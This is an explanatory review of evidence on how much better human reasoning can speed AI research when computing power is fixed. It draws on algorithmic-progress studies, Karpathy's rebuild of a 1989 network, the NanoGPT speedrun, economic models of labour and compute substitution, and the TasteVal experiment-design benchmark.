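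Better reasoning can still help here. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with small models by measuring how the gap changed with size, not just how large it was at one size, although they already knew which design to examine. The balance between model size and data is an even better example. A 2020 paper led by Jared Kaplan gave a recipe that turned out to be wrong. Later researchers traced the mistake partly to the paper's small experiments, but also to how it counted a model's adjustable values and to its use of the same warm-up period (a gentle start to training) for every model. Someone who had thought harder about the counting and the warm-up might have found some of the 3.7-fold gain earlier, with no extra chips.

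When gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever larger models, all built to the same modern design. Their efficiency advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two. The growth over the LSTM can look like continuing algorithmic progress, but it comes from applying the same design with more compute.

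*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses an extreme version of this as a formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If A is 10 and T is 4, capability is 16. Raising A to 100 leaves capability at 16, while doubling the compute raises it to 64. But the paper also suggests that the historical pattern may have arisen because researchers expected to have more compute and so developed methods suited to large scale. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for and found different methods. In that case, the record understates what good thinkers can do without new hardware.

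Some of the progress came from better data. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 researchers could start with the whole internet and train a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han conclude that better data accounts for most of the progress in pretraining, though they call it naive to infer that work on the models themselves mattered much less. Gundlach, in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, thinks that how developers used their data mattered more than its quality. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, and might have trained it much more efficiently by collecting more text instead. That would have required better knowledge of how to train a model, but not better chips.

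### A 1989 network with modern ideas

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a neural network from 1989 to find out how much modern ideas would have helped at the time. LeCun and colleagues had made the original to read handwritten digits from postal addresses. It had fewer than 10,000 adjustable values and learned from 7,291 tiny images. Training took three days on a workstation in 1989 and about 90 seconds on Karpathy's laptop. The original misread 102 of 2,007 test digits. His copy misread 82, probably because he had to reconstruct the lost dataset from a similar one.

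Karpathy then updated the methods. He changed how the network measured its errors and how it adjusted its values, which together reduced the mistakes to 72. Shifting the training images slightly to add variety brought them down to 43. He then added dropout, which switches off a random selection of neurons at each step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. The mistakes fell to 32, about 60% fewer than when he started. Training took nearly four times as long, which would have meant about twelve days in 1989.

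After that, his other ideas stopped helping much, including a miniature transformer. Many later inventions only matter in much larger networks. More data did help, and he could get it easily because the modern dataset has about seven times as many images. The number of misread digits was as follows:

| | 1989 methods | Modern methods |
|---|---|---|
| 7,291 training images | 82 | 32 |
| 50,000 training images | 54 | 24 |

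Ideas and data together removed 58 mistakes. The ideas get credit for 50 of these if they come first, but only 30 if the data comes first. Neither order is more correct, so there is no single answer to how much of the improvement came from ideas, even in an experiment this small and well controlled. Estimates for the whole field have the same problem.

Karpathy also had the advantage of knowing which ideas had worked. Someone in 1989 with fifty plausible ideas and one workstation would have needed about five months to try each once, at three days a run. On Karpathy's laptop, fifty runs take 75 minutes. Faster computers therefore help people find ideas as well as use them, and some of the progress credited to ideas is really due to the machines that made them quick to test. Karpathy concluded that if he were sent back to 1989, he would eventually be unable to improve the system without a bigger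 computer.

### Could deep learning have come earlier?

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, took over AI research after AlexNet's success in 2012, although its basic ideas were decades old. Geoffrey Hinton, one of its pioneers, has given four reasons why it didn't work in the 1980s. The datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers chose bad starting values for their networks, and they used the wrong kind of function inside each neuron. The last two were mistakes that better thinking might have corrected.

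The wrong function is a less clear case of misjudgment than it seems. Kunihiko Fukushima used the better one, which replaces negative numbers with zero, in 1969, but it became standard only around 2011. When Karpathy put this function into the 1989 network without his other changes, it made little difference. A careful researcher who ran that test at the time would have gone back to the old function, and she would have been right about that network.

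Dropout is a better example of an idea that people could have had much sooner. Hinton's group introduced it in 2012, but it takes only a few lines of code and would have run on a 1989 workstation. Karpathy credits it with most of the final reduction in mistakes in his experiment, from 43 to 32. Apparently, nobody had thought of it earlier, or nobody who had took it seriously enough to make it known. It would not have brought the deep learning boom forward to 1990, because the large networks and datasets were still out of reach, but it might have persuaded more people to keep working on neural networks.

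Many researchers stopped working on neural networks after a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed what the simplest ones could not do, and the approach was unfashionable again in the early 2000s. But misjudgment can't have delayed AlexNet by more than about three years once its ingredients were available. In 2007 Nvidia released software that made its GPUs much easier to use for general calculation. ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs used to train and test AlexNet, appeared in 2009, and AlexNet followed in 2012. Better thinkers might have built ImageNet sooner, since it needed photographs from the internet and a lot of cheap labour, but no new science. The web itself was young, though, so this would have saved a few years at most.

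Simultaneous discovery also suggests that advances came when the field was ready for them, and that individual brilliance had a limited effect on the timing. In the mid-1980s, LeCun, David Parker, and a team that included Hinton all published versions of backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each value in a network should change. If any one of them had been twice as clever, the field would have had the method perhaps a year sooner. But Seppo Linnainmaa had published the underlying mathematics in 1970, and Paul Werbos had developed a related method in his 1974 thesis, which suggests that a well-read person could have found backpropagation before they did.

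### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun is a more recent case of people improving their methods without getting more chips. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in record time, using eight GPUs of a fixed type. METR (2026) analysed the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Over that period, 36 contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a factor of 31.

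With help from an AI model, METR classified each record by how original its idea was. Fairly shallow ideas, such as adopting a newly released software library, contributed a factor of about 21 to the speedup. METR also classified the ideas by source. Techniques taken directly from papers or software contributed a factor of 6.7, adaptations 3.0, and new inventions 1.6 (these factors multiply). So most of the speedup came from applying existing knowledge. One of the inventions, a method called Muon for adjusting a model's parameters during training, was later used to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

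The figure of 31 overstates how quickly people make discoveries, because the contest started from a model that lacked several well-known improvements. Gundlach estimates that, starting from GPT-2 in 2019, methods for models of this size improved by a factor of only about 1.6 a year with the data held fixed.

In a follow-up that July, METR (2026) estimated that the records took about 1,650 hours of work, which is less than one person's working year, not counting the research that contestants borrowed. After the easy early gains, each 1% improvement took about 16 hours. These figures are rough because they come from interviews with two leading contributors and from an AI model's guesses based on the code. The time needed for a 1% improvement stayed about the same while the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half. The contributors said that good ideas did become scarcer,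 but that their tools and intuitions had improved enough to compensate.

Most of the hours went into ideas that failed. One contributor estimated about 20 hours of tinkering before finding anything promising for a single record, while another record took ten minutes. Research taste would help here, since a contributor who could recognise half of the failures in advance would save over a quarter of her time. Ten of the 38 contributors were responsible for 90% of the speedup, although METR doesn't say how much of this was due to skill and how much to time spent.

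Some of the gains required careful attention but no theory or extra hardware. For months, a bug had kept one of the program's settings from taking effect. The human contestants missed it, but an AI system called Station found it.

The speedrun comes close to isolating the effect of better ideas, because the chips are fixed and only the methods change. But contestants can't try their ideas on large models, so the contest leaves out the kind of progress that Gundlach and colleagues found most important. Gundlach reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, thinks some of the winning tricks are unlikely to work on larger models. The contest is therefore good evidence that careful thought can make a small model much faster to train, but weaker evidence that it can do the same for the models companies are spending billions on.

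### What researchers say limits them

One speedrun contributor told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The two people METR interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records. This fits Sutskever's complaint that there are more companies than ideas, although he was talking about laboratories with far larger budgets.

Older surveys by AI Impacts, a research group, covered many more people. The group asked AI researchers to imagine that the previous decade had provided only half as much of one input, such as researchers' effort or the fall in the price of computing. In each case, they thought progress would have been considerably slower. This suggests that researchers don't think any single input accounts for all the progress. It is weaker evidence about better reasoning, because halving effort reduces the hours worked without changing the quality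 of the thinking. The respondents were also judging a hypothetical past.

*The Main Resource is the Human*, published in 2023 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, reports a survey of more than 400 AI researchers. The researchers were more likely to cite a shortage of talent as a constraint on their work than a shortage of compute. Better reasoning would provide something closer to talent than to compute, although a laboratory that wants more talent may just want more people. The survey also dates from the start of the ChatGPT boom, before companies were competing for chips on anything like the present scale.

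Whether people say they are limited by ideas or by compute probably depends on how much compute their experiments need. A speedrun contestant can test an idea in a couple of minutes, so it makes sense that she runs out of ideas before compute. METR notes that a company may not learn the true value of a new pretraining method for a leading commercial model until it has spent millions of dollars on training.

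## How much can better thinking do when computing power is fixed?

Economists model research much as they model a factory, with people and equipment as inputs and findings as the output. These models can be used to calculate how much faster AI research would go if researchers thought better but had no more chips. Most of the recent work is about whether AI systems could rapidly speed up their own development, but the same arithmetic applies to human researchers.

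### Thinking and compute as two inputs

In the standard model, research output Y, such as the pace at which methods improve, depends on the amount of thinking, L, and the compute available for experiments, K:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)K^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here, a is the weight given to thinking, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If σ is above 1, enough of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

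The case σ = 0.5 is the easiest to picture. Suppose each finding takes a researcher two weeks of thinking and then two weeks of waiting for training runs. If she thinks twice as fast, a finding takes three weeks instead of four, so her output is 1.33 times as high. If her thinking takes no time, a finding still takes two weeks, so her output can at most double. With a = 0.5, the formula gives the same results. At higher values of σ, she can replace some training runs with extra thinking, perhaps by working out on paper that an experiment would fail.

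With a = 0.5 and the same compute throughout, output rises by these factors:

| Thinking multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no ceiling | no ceiling |

So it hardly matters whether σ is 0.5 or 2 when the improvement in thinking is modest. A σ close to zero is the exception. At 0.2, doubling the amount of thinking adds only 17% to output, and at zero it adds nothing. The value of σ matters more than almost anything else when the improvement is enormous, such as the arrival of millions of AI researchers.

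For small improvements, the weight a can matter more than σ. In theory, a company that spends its money well gives each input a share of the budget equal to its weight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training models. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill likewise give compute about two-thirds of the weight. With a = 1/3, doubling the amount of thinking raises output by only 20% to 30%.

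The analysis above treats better reasoning only as more thinking. But a better reasoner may also learn more from each experiment, by choosing more informative experiments or misreading fewer results. Learning more per experiment has the same effect as increasing K. If better reasoning doubles both the amount of useful thinking and what each experiment yields, output doubles at every value of σ, because both inputs have effectively doubled.

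Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) define research taste this way in *TasteVal*, which tests how well AI models design experiments and interpret their results. They score this skill as a compute multiplier and conclude that doubling it is as good as doubling the compute available for experiments. In their test, though, each researcher has one chip and runs one experiment at a time, so twice the skill means finishing in half the time on the same chip. A researcher with twice the skill but half as many chips and the usual amount of time might do worse or better.

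Choosing good experiments is arguably what L was supposed to measure, so counting it again under K may exaggerate the benefit. The model was designed for countable inputs, such as workers and machines, and good judgment doesn't fit neatly under either. With a = 0.5, a researcher who is "twice as good" might therefore raise output by a third or double it, depending on what she is twice as good at. That range is much wider than the one from varying σ between 0.5 and 2.

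### Evidence from AI companies' budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. During that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, but wages fell as a share of the companies' spending, evidently because the companies bought so much more compute per employee. If people and compute were hard to substitute, the companies would have kept them in fairly steady proportions, and the share of wages would have grown. Whitfill and Wu's estimate of σ was 2.58, which would mean that thinking can replace compute quite easily.

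Their second estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the left-and-right-shoes case. This estimate differs from the first because it counts experiments instead of raw compute. As the largest models grow, an experiment nearly as large as those models takes more compute, so its price has risen faster than wages. If companies spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is becoming relatively more expensive, they probably can't replace it with something else.

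The answer depends almost entirely on whether research needs experiments close in size to the largest models. The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, even though it is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a very different estimate, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training.

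The higher estimate of σ, 2.58, is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu call their results qualitatively similar in every check, but of these estimates only 0.89 implies a ceiling on output. This hardly matters for human reasoning, because with a = 0.5 the ceiling would be roughly 300 times current output.

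The estimate near zero looks much worse for better reasoning, but better reasoning could still help through another term in Whitfill and Wu's equations. This term, x, measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If an experiment a thousandth the size of the largest training runs is just as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed, which is reasonable if the extra researchers are no better than the old ones, but a better reasoner could raise it, for example by noticing that a method's advantage grows with model size. Raising x helps most when compute is the tightest bottleneck. If experiments are the scarce input and σ is zero, doubling x doubles output, whereas doubling the number of ordinary researchers achieves nothing.

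Experiments or surveys could measure σ better than guesses about old budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that companies could give teams random amounts of labour and compute. Asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both would be cheaper. Neither method would show the value of better researchers unless it also varied researchers' ability.

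### Could researchers run out of useful experiments?

The argument for a compute bottleneck is that researchers have to test training methods, which takes chips. Better researchers would waste fewer chips, but once they had removed the waste, further thinking wouldn't help. And as they used up the easy discoveries, each new one would take more experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) answers this objection as it applies to AI systems that do research. It discusses a more precise version from Epoch AI, which uses the σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing, about 0.7. With a = 0.5, this would limit AI research to about six times its current pace, however many geniuses worked on it. Other estimates from the wider economy imply limits between 2 and 100 times the current pace.

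Forethought distrusts these figures partly because the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold in the underlying data. It calls using them to predict the effect of a thousand times as much thinking "truly heroic". This objection is good against forecasts about AI but weak here, since a realistic improvement in human reasoning might well stay within the twofold range. Using the manufacturing figure, doubling the amount of thinking raises output by 38%.

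A more relevant complaint is that the economic estimates compare places with more and fewer workers, and don't measure the effect of making workers more intelligent. An AI laboratory probably has more use for intelligence than a factory does. Its researchers can design smaller experiments, stop bad runs early, and make every part of the software more efficient. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six. At the manufacturing σ, getting the same speedup by adding ordinary researchers would take a practically unlimited number of them. So either the eight were too optimistic, or making researchers better helps in ways that hiring more of them doesn't. Eight guesses are not much evidence, and it would be hard to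 raise a whole company to the level of its best employee.

Forethought also points out that better methods let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, they can run twice as many experiments on such models. This doesn't help if only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, because companies use their more efficient methods to build more capable models, and the largest runs use as much compute as before. Forethought replies that the world can run far fewer of these near-frontier experiments than ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. That counts against near-frontier experiments being the only input that matters, but they could still be one of two important inputs, since the number of AI researchers also grew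 a great deal over those years and may have made up for the shortage.

Forethought concludes that ρ probably lies between −0.2 and 0, which puts the limit at 32 times the current pace or higher. It bases this largely on the judgment that lower limits are implausible, and it presents the whole analysis as a rough note.

### Three imaginary companies

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that worse and slower researchers would probably slow a company down noticeably, which is a reason to doubt that better and faster ones would hardly speed it up. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), by Greenblatt and Lifland, compares three imaginary companies. Each has the same total compute, equal to 10 million H100s (a type of Nvidia chip) running for a year, but they differ in how much thinking their researchers can do while using it.

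| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | median at a leading AI company | normal mix at a leading AI company | level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they experience a calendar year as fifty years. Readers are meant to ignore practical problems, such as whether SlowCorp could finish a long training run in a week.

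Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. Moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large an improvement as moving from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should speed up progress at least tenfold. His best guess is about twentyfold.

This assumes that the returns to thinking don't suddenly fall at the human level. To defend that assumption, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than we do and whose AI researchers are only as good as our median ones. To them, our ordinary companies would seem futuristic and sped-up. If the aliens concluded that their research was limited by compute and would gain little from faster minds, they would be wrong. Greenblatt and Lifland think we can't be confident that we aren't in the same position.

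The guess of a twentyfold speedup is for a far bigger change than any improvement in human reasoning, but it can be scaled down. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that 50 times as many workers are worth only about three times as much (50^0.3), because large groups are hard to use well. Combined with the 50-fold increase in speed, that makes about 160 times as much effective thinking, before counting any improvement in ability. If every doubling of thinking speeds up progress by the same proportion, each one multiplies the rate of progress by about 1.5, or somewhat less once the improvement in ability is counted. Even the estimates of people who expect AI researchers to transform the field therefore imply a gain of less than half from twice as much human thinking, close to the figures for σ = 1 and σ = 2.

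One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that SlowCorp would have 625,000 H100s for each researcher, and that nobody would know what to do with them. Current methods suit the current ratio of people to chips, so SlowCorp would struggle partly because the change was so abrupt. If AI research had always had SlowCorp's ratio, people would have built automated searches and training runs that finish in a day. SlowCorp would still be slow in that world, but nobody can say how slow. The twentyfold guess is persuasive because SlowCorp's failure seems obvious, so this objection weakens the argument considerably.

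Greenblatt had argued that neither input can be a strict bottleneck, because research compute has increased more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet and has remained useful throughout. Another commenter replied that the number of experiments near the largest scale had not increased in this way, and that researchers could not have invented reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which were too weak to show any benefit. Greenblatt suggested that a company with abundant thinking could deliberately build smaller models. If it gave up a factor of about 1,000 in training compute, he estimated, it would lose a little over four years of algorithmic progress but could run many more experiments close to its chosen scale. This is a real option for AutomatedCorp, which might recover the four years quickly, but it is much less attractive to a company whose researchers have become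 only 50% more productive.

A third objection was that extra time to think between experiments probably brings quickly diminishing returns, because a researcher may run out of useful things to think about until the next result arrives. The commenter also suspected that researchers acquire taste mainly by running experiments. If so, experiments limit how good a researcher can become, as well as how much she can find out.

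### Ideas that get harder to find

These figures describe a single moment, but a gain in research output may fade over time because new ideas become harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb showed that many industries need ever more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. In their best-known example, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

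Economists often describe how research effort improves methods with a model that Jones published in 1995. If A is the quality of methods and R is research effort, the growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ/A^β. More effort makes A grow faster, but each improvement makes the next one harder, so effort has to keep growing for methods to improve at a steady rate.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives a rough guess that algorithmic efficiency and research effort in AI both triple each year. Suppose better reasoning suddenly doubles effective research effort while the numbers of people and chips keep growing as before. Laboratories then have the effective effort they would otherwise have reached about seven and a half months later, because effort that triples in a year doubles in that time. In Jones's model, their methods gradually move ahead of where they would otherwise have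 been, until the lead levels off at seven and a half months. If effort rises by a factor of 1.33 to 1.46 instead, the lead levels off at three or four months.

That seems a disappointing gain from making every researcher twice as good at thinking. It is small because the improvement happens once, while other inputs keep growing extremely fast, and AI agents may be making them grow even faster. According to OpenAI figures quoted in the paper, the share of the company's research compute used by internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If total effort doubles every few months, better human reasoning makes progress arrive a few months sooner at most.

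The result is quite different if the inputs stop growing. If the supply of chips levels off, companies stop hiring, and doubling the effort doubles the immediate pace of progress, then doubling it also halves the wait for every later milestone. A milestone twenty years away would be ten years away. Better reasoning is therefore worth more when money and chips are running short than during a boom like the present one.

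Jones's model assumes that everyone is searching for the same ideas and that better researchers only find them sooner. If there are ideas that most researchers could never find, a better researcher could save much more than a few months, and the field's past growth provides no way to estimate how much more.

### Better minds and more minds

Doubling a factory's workers and machines can double its output, but two research teams may not make twice as many discoveries as one, because they may discover the same thing. Phil Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that most models of automated research overlook this. He says extra researchers help only as far as people can divide a problem into different tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

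He thinks a project can use only so much effort at any given time. No number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools can raise the limit, such as Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. But if the number of AI researchers grows faster than the ability to coordinate them, much of their work will be redundant.

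Better minds avoid part of this problem. In a made-up case, ten experiments look equally promising, but only two would lead to an improvement. A team with enough compute for five experiments chooses them at random and finds one improvement on average. A second team of the same size, which doesn't talk to the first, also chooses five at random. Together they use twice the compute, but on average they try only 7.5 different experiments and find 1.5 improvements. A single team whose members can tell in advance that four of the ten experiments will fail picks five of the remaining six and finds 1.67 improvements on average, using half as much compute as the two ordinary teams.

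Two ordinary teams that shared their plans would find both improvements, so better organisation can sometimes do more than better judgment. But they would need enough compute to run all ten experiments. With enough for only five, better judgment would help a single team choose which ones to run, but coordination wouldn't.

Trammell lists greater intelligence and better research taste among the ways AI could speed up research without adding researchers. He also lists diversity, and suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. This suggests that improving human reasoning could lead to duplicated work. If every researcher learned the same methods and became equally good at spotting the best experiment, they might all try to run it unless they told each other what they were doing.

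Better thinking is also limited by work that must be done in order. A training run consists largely of calculations that must wait for earlier ones, and it takes as long for a brilliant researcher as for a dull one. But the brilliant researcher may be able to reach the answer in three rounds of experiments when others need six, which reduces the number of steps in the sequence in a way that adding people to the team does not.

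In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky made an early attempt to separate the effects of larger brains, faster thinking and larger populations. He asked how much more cognitive work one gets by investing in a better mind. He thought human evolution showed no sign of sharply diminishing returns to better brains. That is some reason to expect large benefits from intelligence in general, but it is a poor guide to AI research, because early humans didn't need scarce computer chips to test their ideas.

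*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) formally models the distinction between quality and quantity in AI researchers. Greater efficiency provides more AI research from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. Because the tasks complement one another, a large supply of AI labour on some can't fully make up for a lack of it on others, so efficiency and capability aren't interchangeable. The same could be true of people. Ten competent researchers may never ask the question that one exceptional researcher would ask, and everyone's later work may depend on it. But the model covers only thinking and deliberately leaves out possible shortages of experiments.

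*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how many extra copies of an AI model a gain in capability is worth. It multiplies the amount of AI labour by C^γ, where C is a measure of capability and γ is the return to capability relative to running more copies. Older research on trading training compute for inference compute implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3. On the paper's scale, an extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index is then worth 16% to 35% more copies of the same model. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so one copy of Opus would be worth between 11 and about 120 copies of Sonnet. The range is wide because the difference in γ compounds with every point.

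None of these figures apply directly to people. People have no scores on Epoch's index, and the estimate combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models. The formula also assumes that an excellent researcher is worth some fixed number of ordinary ones, which is the point in dispute. If that is true of people, excellent researchers run into the same bottlenecks as a larger staff. Replacing an ordinary researcher with someone worth two would raise output no more than hiring one extra ordinary researcher. Replacing everyone in a laboratory this way would raise its output by 26%, if thinking has a weight of one third and σ = 1.

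The paper acknowledges that the effect of more capable researchers depends on poorly understood "returns to intelligence", and it leaves modelling research taste to future work. Companies' hiring records are unlikely to reveal these returns. As Greenblatt and Lifland point out, an AI company can't get much better or faster employees just by paying more, so no company has ever been able to double the quality of its thinking and observe the effect.

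## Do researchers who reason better make faster progress?

The economists' formulas require an estimate of how much more a good researcher discovers than an average one with the same equipment. In AI research, the closest to a direct measurement is an experiment published in October 2026, in which people and AI models directed small research projects under the same conditions. The evidence on people alone is older and comes mostly from mathematics and other sciences.

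### Directing research on one chip

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn divide each research project into two jobs. A Researcher, who can be a person or an AI model, describes each experiment in words and decides what to conclude from the results. A Coder writes the program, runs the experiment and reports the numbers. The Coder is always the same AI agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, and nobody tells it whether the Researcher is human. The Coder is not allowed to suggest what to try next or explain why something worked. A separate monitoring model rejects descriptions that would leave important choices to the Coder. Apart from luck, any difference between two attempts should come from how the Researchers choose experiments and interpret the results.

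The eight tasks include choosing training data, training small language models and making models resist malicious prompts. Each Researcher gets 40 hours on one H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret, but they published a similar, unused one. In it, the Researcher has to pick 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. The score is the average error, across all nine languages, of a small model trained on that text. Many of the pages are menus, cookie notices or spam, and there are 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese but only 12 million of Zulu. A sensible first experiment gives every language an equal share, which means repeating the Zulu text between four and five times. The Researcher then has to decide whether to spend the next few hours of chip time on filtering out junk, reducing the repetition or changing the training settings.

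For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts had the same Coder and chip, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

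The score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert's final result takes 40 hours of computing and a model matches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20, or 2. If the model never matches the expert's final result, the calculation uses the model's final result instead. If the model took 40 hours to reach that result and the expert took 10, the multiplier is 10/40, or 0.25.

The table gives some of the scores. "Final result" measures how good the finished work was, regardless of the time taken, on a scale where a trivial solution gets 0 and the best expert gets 1.

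| Researcher | Compute multiplier | 95% confidence interval | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.15–4.37 | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 | 0.75–3.70 | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 0.77–3.02 | 1.13 |
| Best expert on each task | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 0.45–1.78 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.16–0.54 | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 | 0.03–0.14 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.08 | 0.22 |

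Opus 5.5 beat the best experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost of an average expert attempt. Fable 5.1 and Astra probably beat them too, but their intervals include 1. The best experts matched o1's final result with only about 7% of its computing time, or less than three hours out of forty. Both used the same chip and the same Coder, so poor choices of experiment wasted most of o1's compute. At this scale, at least, the pace of progress depends on much more than the amount of compute.

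On these tasks, good judgment does more to reach a known level sooner than to go far beyond it. Opus 5.5 reached the experts' level in less than half the time, but its finished work was only 14% better. Scores tend to flatten out towards the end of a project, so even a slightly better result can take many more hours of computing. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final results, however, have doubled about every 15 months throughout.

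### What good judgment consisted of

In the strongest human attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the experts first ran the same training several times with different random starting values to measure how much the score varied by chance. They later ignored any gain from a single run that was smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with new starting values, and Jaffe and Sherburn judged models in general to be worse than the experts at deciding whether a result was meaningful. The best models could therefore improve by routinely checking how much their scores vary by chance, which doesn't require great brilliance.

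People also tended to change one thing at a time, and they gave up on unpromising experiments more readily. In the best attempts, experts proposed about 49 experiments and cancelled five partway through, while Opus 5.5 proposed about 24 and cancelled one or two. The counts aren't strictly comparable, because models such as Fable 5.1 often combined several training runs in one experiment, which also made it harder to abandon an idea early.

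Models differ in knowledge as well as reasoning, so comparing a model with itself gives better evidence on the value of thinking. Claude Opus 5.0 had a compute multiplier of 0.58 when set to reason briefly and 1.29 when set to reason as much as it could, though both figures are very uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn then built a version that could not sit idle during an experiment until it had written 200,000 tokens of reasoning and other output. This version often predicted a numerical result in advance, listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment, and read more of the literature. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version at its maximum setting, but the confidence interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra deliberation may have helped a great deal or not at all.

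If thinking can replace experiments, a good researcher should be able to predict some results without running anything. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the earlier results from the same projects. Repeating the previous score gave an average error of 0.608 on their scale. Because training varies randomly, even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211. The best models' error was about halfway between the two. The models could therefore predict a fair part of what researchers learned about the score by running these experiments. A researcher who could do the same could save her chip time for the experiments whose results are hardest to guess.

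Nobody won by inventing a new method. An AI model classified 540 of the models' chosen solutions by originality and found none with a component missing from the literature. It also found no inventions among roughly 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts, including failed ones. The experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their solutions combined known techniques, 20% followed a standard recipe, and 8% changed the structure of a known component. The multiplier therefore measures skill at using existing ideas. The lack of inventions doesn't show that they are unimportant, because forty hours on one chip leaves little opportunity for a fundamental discovery. But if strong AI requires an idea that nobody has had, TasteVal can't show which person or model is most likely to have it.

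### From one chip to a laboratory

The most useful figure for judging human reasoning would be the compute multiplier of one expert relative to another. Jaffe and Sherburn report "a large variance in human performance" and plot the spread, but they don't calculate it. Their baseline is the best of about three attempts per task, which hides how far behind the others were. Each expert attempted a task only once, compared with six attempts per model, so the differences between experts also include luck, and even a twofold gap between two people might reverse on another day.

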